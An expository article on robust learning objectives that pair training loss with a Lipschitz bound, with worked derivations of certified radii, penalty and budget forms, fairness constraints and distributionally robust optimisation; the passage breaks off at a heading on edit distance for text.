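# Robust learning objectives that combine fit to training labels with a Lipschitz bound on output change

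## What it means to fit the labels and limit output change

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. In supervised learning, a designer collects inputs whose correct classes are known, picks a flexible family of functions such as neural networks, and runs an optimisation algorithm that searches the family for a function that reproduces those classes. Robust learning also requires the output to change little when the input changes little. A Lipschitz bound is one exact way to impose this requirement. It limits the ratio of output change to input change. The bound is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down an inequality of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series, according to the historical note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026).

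### How a small change flips a prediction

Ordinary training does not limit output change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a labelled photograph from the ImageNet collection to fool GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. They raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, choosing each direction to increase the classifier's error. The eye cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet's predicted class changed.

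Goodfellow and colleagues give a mostly arithmetic explanation of why tiny pixel changes can greatly change a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, and every weight has size 0.01. Moving each pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5, although each pixel contributes only 0.00007. Random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only about 0.03, because the contributions mostly cancel. They argue that common neural networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

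Attacks of this kind are older than the GoogLeNet example. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks the input, within a set distance of the original, that pushes the classifier's score furthest towards the wrong side. They solved it by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. On handwritten digits, the method altered a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", although the picture only weakly resembled a 7. A second test targeted detectors of malicious PDF files. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

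In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently reported the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the perturbed inputs "adversarial examples". Brau and colleagues recount that Szegedy's team examined a possible cause by treating the network as a chain of layers and bounding how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The bounds were very large. A large bound leaves open whether a harmful small change exists. Ruling one out requires a small bound, which is the idea behind the objective below.

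### Data, scores and losses

The training data are n pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n). Each x_i is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and each label y_i is the class x_i belongs to. The model computes a score function f, which has one real-valued output per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

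A loss ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) measures how poorly the scores f(x_i) fit the label y_i. Squared error adds up the squared differences between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy first converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to 1. The loss is then minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability.

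With scores of 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for fox, softmax gives cat a probability of 0.82 and dog a probability of 0.11. The cross-entropy is 0.20 if the label is cat and 2.20 if it is dog. Squared error on the same scores is 5.25 for cat and 9.25 for dog. The error for cat is high even though the prediction is right, because squared error also penalizes a score above the target of 1. The training loss is the sum of ℓ over all n training points.

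### Distance and the Lipschitz constant

"Small change" needs a distance. The default here is Euclidean: ‖x − x′‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x′, and the same formula measures the distance between two score vectors. The Lipschitz constant of f is then

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of inputs x ≠ x′.

Martinet and Bungert (2026) use this definition for a single score in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, so Lip(f) is the steepest average slope between any two inputs. If a function is differentiable, has one output, and is defined on a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, Lip(f) equals the greatest length of its gradient (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).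 Some familiar functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, x² has none on the real line because its slope grows without limit.

For a weighted sum, the gradient is the vector of weights, so the Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean length of that vector. In the example with 150,000 pixels, this is 0.01 × √150,000 ≈ 3.87. The perturbation has length 0.007 × √150,000 ≈ 2.71. The product of the two, 10.5, is the most that any perturbation of that length can change the score, and it equals the change this perturbation caused.

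### The objective

The designer picks a number L, the Lipschitz bound, and solves:

minimise over f:  Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), summed over i = 1, …, n

subject to:  ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The unknown is a function, f. In *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) search over all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, while in practice a designer usually searches over the weights of one network. The Lipschitz bound L is fixed before the search starts and is measured in score change per unit of input distance. With L = 2, an input change of length 0.1 may move the score vector by at most 0.2.

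The first line sums over n known points. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the sum has 60,000 terms, and a computer can evaluate all of them. The second line has no index i and does not use labels. It applies to every pair of inputs x and x′, including images that nobody has collected yet and grey static. The MNIST training images alone form about 1.8 billion pairs, and the constraint covers infinitely many more because it treats pixel values as continuous. Evaluating f at a single pair that violates the constraint is enough to refute it, but no finite number of evaluations can confirm it. Confirming it requires an argument about the whole function, for instance one that starts from the network's weights.

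Published versions of this problem differ. Martinet and Bungert, like Krishnan and colleagues, write an average over a probability distribution in place of the sum. When the distribution is just the n training points with equal weight, the two objectives differ by a factor of n and have the same solutions. Penalty forms, such as the one in *Sparsest Univariate Learning Models Under Lipschitz Constraint* (2021), add a multiple of Lip(f) to the training loss, while loss-budget forms minimise Lip(f) under a cap on the loss. Some methods impose the Lipschitz inequality on only some pairs of points.

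Neither the training loss nor the Lipschitz constraint is enough alone. Without the constraint, the search algorithm may return an f that rises by any amount between neighbouring inputs. The constraint alone is trivial to satisfy, because a function that returns the same scores for every input has Lipschitz constant 0, which meets every bound. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that such constant functions become optimal under their training method when the designer demands extreme robustness. Constant functions fit the labels poorly. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy, for example, a constant score of zero gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 at every training point, however easy the point is.

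### Why the bound applies to scores and not to labels

A classifier that ever changes its answer cannot have a Lipschitz bound on its predicted class. Brau and colleagues explain that every Lipschitz function is continuous, but the predicted class jumps at the boundary between two classes.

A halving argument shows how fast the ratio of output change to input change grows. If the classes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, two different labels are always at least 1 apart. When two inputs at distance D have different predicted labels, the label of their midpoint differs from that of at least one end. The midpoint and that end are then two inputs with different labels at half the distance, and the step can be repeated. After k halvings, two inputs only D/2^k apart still have labels that differ by at least 1. The ratio is then at least 2^k/D, which exceeds any L for large enough k. The argument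 requires every midpoint to be a valid input, which is true of the set of all possible images with continuous pixel values.

Scores don't have this problem because they can change gradually. As the cat score falls slightly and the dog score rises slightly, the predicted class changes from cat to dog where the two are equal, without a jump in either score.

When a network ends in a softmax layer, Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the bound to the scores that enter the layer. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so they are enough to determine the predicted class. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, so a Lipschitz bound of L on the scores also gives a bound of L/2 on the probabilities.

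### From margin to certified radius

A bound on scores becomes a guarantee about the predicted class by way of the margin. For an input x with correct class y, the margin is

M(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when another class scores higher. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal, input-specific lower bounds on how large a change to the input must be to alter a classifier's decision. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved a version that needs only the margin and one Lipschitz bound for the whole score vector.

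The proof is short. Add a perturbation δ to x, and write a = f(x + δ) − f(x) for the change in the scores. The Lipschitz bound says that ‖a‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. After the perturbation, the lead of class y over any rival j is

f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) = [f_y(x) − f_j(x)] + (a_y − a_j).

The bracket is at least M(x), by the definition of the margin. For the other term, note that (a_y − a_j)² ≤ 2(a_y² + a_j²), because the right side minus the left is (a_y + a_j)², which is never negative. Since a_y² + a_j² is at most ‖a‖², the term a_y − a_j cannot fall below −√2·‖a‖, and therefore not below −√2·L‖δ‖. Putting the two together,

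f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ M(x) − √2·L‖δ‖.

The right side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, M(x) / (√2·L). Within this radius, no other class can score as high as the correct one. The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the correct class's score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and one other class's score rises by the same amount.

With the earlier scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, where cat is the correct class, the margin is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. If L = 2, the certified radius is 2.0 / (1.414 × 2) ≈ 0.71. A perturbation of length 0.5 can shrink the margin by at most 1.41, leaving at least 0.59. At length 0.8, the bound allows a decrease of 2.26, which exceeds the margin, so the prediction might stay the same but is no longer guaranteed to. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.71 covers a change of about 6 grey levels out of 255 in every pixel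 at once, or a change to a single pixel of up to 70% of its range.

The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so neither high scores nor a low Lipschitz constant alone is evidence of robustness.

With two classes and a single score, the formula has no √2 factor. The sign cannot change until the score has moved by |f(x)|, so the radius is |f(x)|/L. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) uses this to show how much robustness a Lipschitz bound could guarantee in principle. If inputs with opposite labels lie at least c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c equals the correct label, +1 or −1, at every data point. Its certified radius at those points is 1/(2/c) = c/2. If two points with opposite labels are exactly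 c apart, no classifier could guarantee a larger radius for both, because the two protected regions would overlap.

Trained networks can fall far short of this. Tsuzuku and colleagues used a close variant of the formula above to compute radii for a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. The median radius was 0.012, while the perturbations found by an attack algorithm had a median length of 0.97. Most of that gap came from the value used for L, which they estimated was about 40 times the network's actual Lipschitz constant. When they trained the same architecture to enlarge the margin relative to L, the median radius was 1.02.

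### Stable scores, stable classes and correct classes

The objective limits how far the scores move, but the predicted class can still change. If L = 0.1 and the two highest scores are 1.01 and 1.00, an input change of length 0.1 moves the score vector by at most 0.01. That is enough for the higher score to fall by 0.007 and the other to rise by 0.007, which changes the predicted class. Scores can also change a lot without changing the predicted class, as when a small perturbation moves them from 50 and 0 to 30 and 5. Whether a given change in scores can alter the predicted class depends on the margin, so a designer needs the training loss to increase margins while the constraint keeps L small.

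The derivation of the certified radius also holds when y is the highest-scoring class, correct or not, so a stable prediction may be wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For example, no perturbation can change the prediction of a classifier that labels every input "cat", but on a test set with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least ε, the perturbation size that the designer wants the model to withstand.

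Even this measure depends on the assumption that the true class does not change within distance ε of the input. The digit experiments of Biggio and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. In one variant of their attack, they added a term that favours inputs resembling real examples of the target class, and the altered "3" looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. If such an image were altered further, a person would call it a 7, and a classifier that still answered "3" would be wrong even though its output was stable.

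## Writing the objective as a constraint, a penalty or a loss budget

Low training loss and a low Lipschitz constant usually compete, so a designer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. There are three standard ways to write that decision down:

- Constraint form: minimise Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) subject to Lip(f) ≤ L.
- Penalty form: minimise Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ · Lip(f).
- Budget form: minimise Lip(f) subject to Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) ≤ B.

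In the constraint form, which the previous section used, the designer fixes the Lipschitz bound L and minimises the training loss. In the budget form, the designer fixes B, the highest acceptable training loss, and minimises Lip(f). In the penalty form, the designer sets neither limit, but chooses a weight λ and minimises the training loss plus λ Lip(f), so raising Lip(f) by 1 counts as much as raising the training loss by λ.

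The three forms can be compared on the trade-off curve J(L), the lowest training loss reachable under a Lipschitz bound L. The constraint form sets L, the budget form sets the loss, and the penalty form sets the slope of the curve at the chosen point.

### A two-point example

Suppose the training set has two points: input 0 with label −1, and input 1 with label +1. The loss is squared error, and f may be any function of one real variable. With a = f(0) and b = f(1), the training loss is (a + 1)² + (b − 1)². Because the inputs are 1 apart, any function with these values has a Lipschitz constant of at least |b − a|, and the straight line through (0, a) and (1, b) has a constant of exactly |b − a|.

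For the constraint form, fix the rise r = b − a. The loss becomes (a + 1)² + (a + r − 1)², which is smallest at a = −r/2, where it equals 2(1 − r/2)². This falls as r grows, until it reaches zero at r = 2. The best choice is therefore to use the whole allowance, r = L, as long as L ≤ 2:

J(L) = 2(1 − L/2)² for 0 ≤ L ≤ 2, and J(L) = 0 for L ≥ 2.

With L = 1, the solution between the two inputs is the line f(x) = x − 1/2. It gives scores of −0.5 and 0.5 and a loss of 0.5.

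The best loss J(L) at each Lipschitz constant L is already known, so the penalty form only requires minimising J(L) + λL over L. For λ between 0 and 2, the derivative L − 2 + λ is zero at L = 2 − λ, which is the solution. For λ ≥ 2, the derivative is positive at every L above zero, so the minimum is at L = 0 and the solution is the constant function f = 0. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and every function that passes through both labels is a solution, so L can take any value from 2 upwards.

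In the budget form, solving J(L) = B for L gives L = 2(1 − √(B/2)) for B up to 2. For larger B, the constant function meets the budget.

Each row below describes one function and the settings that produce it.

| Lipschitz bound L | Penalty weight λ | Loss budget B | Scores at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | −0.25, 0.25 |
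| 0 | 2 or more | 2 or more | 0, 0 |

In this example, lowering L below 2 makes the scores steadier but doesn't make the predicted classes harder to change. The scores at the two points have size L/2, so the certified radius stays at 1/2 until L reaches 0.

### Why λ is minus the slope of the curve

In the example, the three forms produce the same set of functions. This holds more generally when f may be any function and the loss is convex in the scores, as squared error and cross-entropy are, because J is then a convex curve. This means that a straight segment between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

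To prove this, take two Lipschitz bounds L₀ and L₁, and let f₀ and f₁ be functions that reach the losses J(L₀) and J(L₁). (If no function reaches the lowest loss exactly, take functions that come as close as desired.) For a number t between 0 and 1, mix them:

f_t(x) = (1 − t) f₀(x) + t f₁(x).

By the triangle inequality,

‖f_t(x) − f_t(x′)‖ ≤ (1 − t)‖f₀(x) − f₀(x′)‖ + t‖f₁(x) − f₁(x′)‖ ≤ [(1 − t)L₀ + tL₁] ‖x − x′‖.

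The mixture therefore satisfies the bound (1 − t)L₀ + tL₁. Because the loss is convex, the training loss of the mixture is at most (1 − t)J(L₀) + tJ(L₁). The best function under the same bound does at least as well, so

J((1 − t)L₀ + tL₁) ≤ (1 − t)J(L₀) + tJ(L₁),

which is the definition of convexity.

The penalty form minimises J(L) + λL. Where J is differentiable and L is above zero, a minimum requires λ = −J′(L). Because J is convex, any L that satisfies this equation is a minimum over the whole curve, so every such point is a solution for some λ. The penalty weight therefore equals the rate at which the loss falls as L increases at the solution. In the two-point example, λ = 1 corresponds to L = 1. Raising L from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, from 0.5 to 0.405, and raises the penalty by a similar amount, 0.1.

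The effect of a given λ depends on the loss. If the two-point example uses the two-class version of cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), the curve becomes J(L) = 2 log(1 + e^(−L/2)). Its slope at L = 0 is −1/2, so every λ of 0.5 or more gives a constant function, while squared error gives a non-constant function for any λ below 2. A designer who changes the loss therefore has to choose λ again. A loss budget of B = 0 has no solution with this cross-entropy, because the loss never reaches zero.

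A convex curve can also have straight segments, where one λ fits many values of L. With absolute error, |a + 1| + |b − 1|, the two-point curve is J(L) = 2 − L, a line of slope −1. Any λ below 1 gives L = 2, and any λ above 1 gives L = 0. At λ = 1 every L from 0 to 2 is equally good, so the penalty form cannot single out L = 1, but the constraint form can.

### Points that no penalty weight reaches

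With a neural network, the designer searches over weights, and the proof can fail. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that the set of weights that satisfy a Lipschitz bound is generally not convex. For J, however, it matters whether the functions can be mixed, and the average of two functions that a network can represent may be one that it cannot.

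The single-neuron network f(x) = v · max(0, wx), with weights v and w, is enough to show the consequence. This function is zero on one side of the origin and a straight line on the other, and its Lipschitz constant is |vw|. We train it with squared error on input 1 with label 2 and input −4 with label 1. The two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, so f can be nonzero at only one of them.

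If it responds to input 1 with slope L, the loss is (2 − L)² + 1. If it responds to input −4, the score there is 4L and the loss is 4 + (1 − 4L)². Up to L ≈ 0.27, responding to input −4 gives the lower loss, because the score there grows four times as fast with L. Above that, responding to input 1 does, because its larger label leaves more loss to remove. J(L) therefore switches from the second formula to the first at L ≈ 0.27, and its slope drops abruptly there, so J is not convex.

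With the penalty λL added, the best slope is L = 2 − λ/2 for a neuron that responds to input 1 and L = (8 − λ)/32 for one that responds to input −4. The two penalised losses are equal at λ = 8/3. Just below that value, the solution has L slightly above 2/3, and just above it, L falls to slightly under 1/6. No λ gives a value between 1/6 and 2/3, but the constraint form can give L = 0.5, with a loss of 3.25.

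Mixing the two competing solutions would fill the gap, but the mixture slopes on both sides of the origin, so it needs two neurons. Larger networks can represent mixtures of smaller ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Gradient-based training may also stop at a local minimum, so two runs with the same λ can end at different values of L. A jump in L as λ varies may therefore come from either the curve or the optimiser.

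### Penalising the square

Some designers use the penalty η · Lip(f)² instead of λ · Lip(f). ul Abdeen and colleagues do this with a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, whose square enters their certificate linearly. Setting the derivative of J(L) + ηL² to zero gives J′(L) = −2ηL, so the two weights are related by λ = 2ηL. The marginal penalty on L now rises with L and is zero at L = 0.

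In the two-point example, the squared penalty gives L = 2/(1 + 2η). Setting η = 0.5 gives L = 1, the same function as λ = 1. No finite η gives a constant function, whereas λ = 2 already does. The squared penalty is therefore safer when the designer is worried that too strong a penalty will keep the function from fitting the labels.

The squared penalty can also reach more points on a nonconvex curve. In the one-neuron example, the two competing solutions are L = 2/(1 + η) and L = 4/(16 + η), and they have equal objective values at η = 4. The range of unreachable L values shrinks from between 1/6 and 2/3 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Setting η = 3 gives L = 0.5, which no λ could produce.

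### Summed loss and mean loss

Many papers and most training programs minimise the mean loss. To keep the same solutions, the designer then has to divide the penalty weight by n as well:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + (λ/n) · Lip(f).

A penalty weight of 0.01 with a mean loss over 50,000 points is equivalent to λ = 500 with a summed loss. Anyone who copies a penalty weight from a paper has to check whether the paper averages or sums the loss.

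The difference matters when the data set grows. Suppose each of the two points in the example appears 100 times. The summed loss is then 100 times as large at every L, and the penalty form gives L = 2 − λ/100. Keeping λ = 1 would give L = 1.99 and almost no smoothing. To keep L = 1, λ has to rise to 100, in proportion to the number of points. With a mean loss, λ stays at 0.5. In the budget form, B also has to grow with n if it caps a sum, but the bound L in the constraint form does not have to change.

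### When to use which form

The constraint form suits cases where the required Lipschitz bound is known before training. The bound may come from a target certified radius. If the designer expects margins of about 2 and wants a radius of 0.5, the formula M(x)/(√2·L) gives L ≤ 2/(1.414 × 0.5) ≈ 2.83. The bound may also come from the stability analysis of a control system that contains the network. Krishnan and colleagues choose a hard constraint because its solution is certain to meet the bound, while a penalty doesn't guarantee any bound on Lip(f) in advance. A model trained with a penalty can still be certified, but only for the Lipschitz constant it has after training.

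The budget form is useful when the designer knows how well a model ought to fit. If 500 measurements have noise with a variance of 0.01, the true function has a summed squared error of about 5, so B = 5 is a sensible budget. Fitting much more closely than that means fitting noise. But some budgets are impossible to meet. If one input appears twice, with labels −1 and +1, every function has a squared error of at least 2 on that pair, so B must be at least 2.

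Krishnan and colleagues also use the budget form as a second step. They first solve the constraint form, then allow the loss to rise slightly above the value they found and look for the smallest Lipschitz constant within that allowance. The second step can help even when no extra loss is allowed. In the two-point example, slope 2 is enough for a perfect fit, but with a bound of L = 4 an optimiser may return a function with slope 4 somewhere. Minimising Lip(f) with B = 0 then reduces the Lipschitz constant to 2.

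The penalty form is the easiest to run because ordinary gradient descent works without a separate procedure for enforcing a constraint. It suits a designer who has no fixed requirement and wants to train at several values of λ to see the trade-off. For networks, the penalty usually has to use a computable bound in place of Lip(f).

### The same constraint in fair classification

The constraint form also appeared in research on discrimination, where the inputs are people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should receive similar treatment. Their classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of rejection, and then draws the outcome at random. They choose M to

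minimise the expected loss, averaged over all people x,

subject to D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their outcome distributions are. The inequality is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1, because the scale of d already includes the constant. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) uses an explicit constant K in place of L.

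Suppose a lender wants to approve one applicant and reject another, but the two are only 0.3 apart. For a yes-or-no outcome, one of the measures that Dwork and colleagues use for D is the difference between the two approval probabilities. Under the Lipschitz bound, the preferred applicant's approval probability can then be at most 30 percentage points higher. If the lender approves the preferred applicant with probability p and the other with probability q, the expected number of decisions against the lender's wishes is (1 − p) + q, which is at least 0.7.

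The outcome probabilities can change gradually, as scores do, so they can satisfy a Lipschitz bound even though the outcome itself cannot. With finitely many people and outcomes, the task is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. For 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 pairs to constrain. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to people outside that set is a further problem.

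Dwork and colleagues have a reason to use a constraint instead of a penalty, because the company that wants the decisions may set the loss, while they expect the distance d to come from outside, for instance from a regulator or a civil rights organisation. Under a penalty, a company with enough to gain could accept a higher penalty and treat similar people differently. It could also multiply its stated loss by ten, which has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. A constraint doesn't let the company trade similar treatment for a lower loss. Its weak point is d, because somebody has to justify a numerical measure of similarity between people, and Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

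Outside fairness, the inequality can also express differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's record can affect what a data analyst sees. It does so when the inputs are databases, D is the largest logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two databases, and d is chosen suitably.

### The penalty weight as a shift in the data

Distributionally robust optimisation gives the penalty weight a meaning in terms of data. Future inputs will not be distributed exactly like the training points, so the designer minimises the largest mean loss over all data distributions within some distance of the training data. This is usually the Wasserstein distance of order 1, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share m of the data over a distance s counts as m·s.

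Let ρ be the largest average distance the training points may move. With 1,000 points, each has weight 0.001, so ρ = 0.05 allows moving every point by 0.05, ten points by 5, or one point by 50.

Suppose for now that only inputs can move, while labels stay fixed. Let C be the Lipschitz constant of the loss ℓ(f(x), y) as a function of the input x, taking the largest value over the labels. Moving a share m over a distance s raises the mean loss by at most C·m·s. Adding up all the movements gives

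worst mean loss ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + ρ·C.

The constant C is at most Lip(ℓ)·Lip(f), where Lip(ℓ) is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the score. Replacing C with this bound gives a penalty on Lip(f). Its weight is ρ·Lip(ℓ) if the loss is averaged over the n training points, or λ = nρ·Lip(ℓ) if the loss is summed. For absolute error, Lip(ℓ) = 1, so 1,000 points and ρ = 0.05 give λ = 50.

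This is only an upper bound, and λ measures the allowed shift exactly only if the two sides are equal. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give a sufficient condition. It requires that, for every training point, there is a location at least ρ away towards which the loss rises at an average rate of C, or as close to C as desired. The worst case then moves a small part of each point's probability to that location. For λ to be exact, C must also equal Lip(ℓ)·Lip(f).

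Linear models with common losses meet both conditions when inputs can take any value. For a linear regression with weights w, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that the worst mean loss equals the mean loss plus ρ·Lip(ℓ)·‖w‖. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, the penalty weight is ρ times that threshold. Results for nonlinear models vary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves an exact equivalence for linear predictors but only an asymptotic one for some smooth families. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, prove an equality for much more general families. A designer who has not checked the conditions for a particular network can still rely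 on the upper bound.

The condition on distant locations can fail when the loss levels off. Chu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with a single data point at z = 0 and a loss of (z + 1)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1. The loss at the data point is 0.5. For ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is correct. For ρ = 3, it gives 2, although the loss can never exceed 1. The condition can also fail when the inputs are bounded. No two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, so there may be no input far enough away for the loss to rise at the full rate.

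Squared error needs a different distance. Its slope grows without limit, so moving a tiny share of the data very far can make the mean loss as large as one likes while the cost stays at ρ. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 prevents this by charging for the squared distance and taking the square root of the total. Chu and colleagues show that, under a similar condition on how the error climbs, the worst mean squared error is then

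(√(mean squared error) + ρ·Lip(f))².

For the two-point example with straight-line functions, the expression in brackets is 1 − L/2 + ρL. If ρ is below 1/2, the minimum is at L = 2, the perfect fit. If ρ is above 1/2, it is at L = 0, the constant function. The minimum switches at ρ = 1/2, the smallest shift that can move both inputs to the midpoint. There they coincide but have opposite labels, so no function can do better than a constant.

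The penalty also depends on the assumption that labels stay fixed, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call counterintuitive because it treats the recorded outputs as free of uncertainty. If moving a label by one unit has transport cost κ, their formula for linear regression gives a penalty proportional to max(‖w‖, 1/κ). With κ = 1, the penalty is the same for every model with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, so it does not push ‖w‖ below 1.

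Perturbations of a fixed size correspond to the Wasserstein distance of order ∞, which limits how far each point may move, even if the other points do not move. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the worst mean loss within radius ε is then the average, over the data, of the highest loss within ε of each point. Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs, is meant to minimise this quantity. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, point out that it depends on the function near each data point, while the order-1 worst case depends on where the loss is steepest. Every shift allowed at order ∞ is also allowed at order 1 with the same radius. A Lipschitz penalty with ρ = ε therefore covers perturbations of size ε, but it also guards against a few points moving very far, which can make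 it stricter than the designer needs.

The shift interpretation also suggests how to change λ as data accumulate. More data bring the training distribution closer to the true one, so ρ can shrink. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result that the distance between the two falls at a rate of n^(−1/(d+1)) for inputs with d entries. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this rate is too slow to help much. At n = 60,000 the factor is 0.986, compared with 1 for a single image. They also cite work showing that a radius proportional to 1/√n is asymptotically optimal, even though the true distribution is no longer guaranteed to lie within that radius. Under that rule, λ = nρ·Lip(ℓ) grows like √n. Four times as much data would double the penalty weight on a summed loss and halve it on a mean loss.

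## Choosing the distance and the pairs of inputs the bound covers

In the inequality ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖, the designer chooses the distance on the right, which determines what input changes count as small, and the pairs (x, x′) for which the inequality has to hold. The default is Euclidean distance over all pairs, but many published methods change one or both.

### Euclidean and largest-coordinate distance

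The main alternative for images is the largest-coordinate distance, ‖x − x′‖_∞, which is the biggest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. Goodfellow and colleagues used it when they changed every pixel of a photograph by at most 0.007.

The two distances allow different perturbations. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean limit of 1 allows an attacker to turn one pixel from black to white. A largest-coordinate limit of 0.1 forbids that but allows a change of 0.1 in all 784 pixels, which has a Euclidean length of 2.8 and so exceeds the Euclidean limit. Protecting against a few broken sensor pixels therefore requires a different distance from protecting against faint noise over the whole image.

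For a perturbation v with d entries, the two lengths satisfy

‖v‖_∞ ≤ ‖v‖ ≤ √d · ‖v‖_∞.

The right-hand part holds because ‖v‖² is a sum of d squares, each at most ‖v‖_∞². A function with a Euclidean Lipschitz bound of L therefore satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ √d · L · ‖x − x′‖_∞.

Converting a Euclidean Lipschitz bound to largest-coordinate distance multiplies the bound by √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and so divides the certified radius by √d. This factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for the 32 × 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A Euclidean radius of 1.58 on MNIST therefore covers every change of up to only 0.056 per pixel, or about 14 grey levels out of 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 8/255 as the standard largest-coordinate perturbation size for CIFAR-10, and a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover it.

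The conversion can greatly overstate the constant. A score that depends on a single pixel has the same Lipschitz constant in both distances, but the formula multiplies it by √d. Calculating the constant directly in the distance of interest is better. For a weighted sum, the largest-coordinate constant is the sum of the absolute weights. With Goodfellow and colleagues' 150,000 weights of size 0.01, this sum is 1,500. The Euclidean constant is 3.87, and multiplying it by √150,000 also gives 1,500, so the conversion is exact in this case.

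*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding rules for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix. The Euclidean constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If both inputs and outputs use the largest-coordinate distance, the constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The certified radius is then M(x)/(2L), by Brau and colleagues' general formula. The √2 becomes a 2 because the correct class's score can fall by L‖δ‖_∞ while a rival's score rises by the same amount.

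Preprocessing also changes L. Many training programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, distances between the rescaled images are four times as large, so a network with L = 1 on rescaled images has L = 4 when distance is measured in original pixel values.

### Edit distance for text

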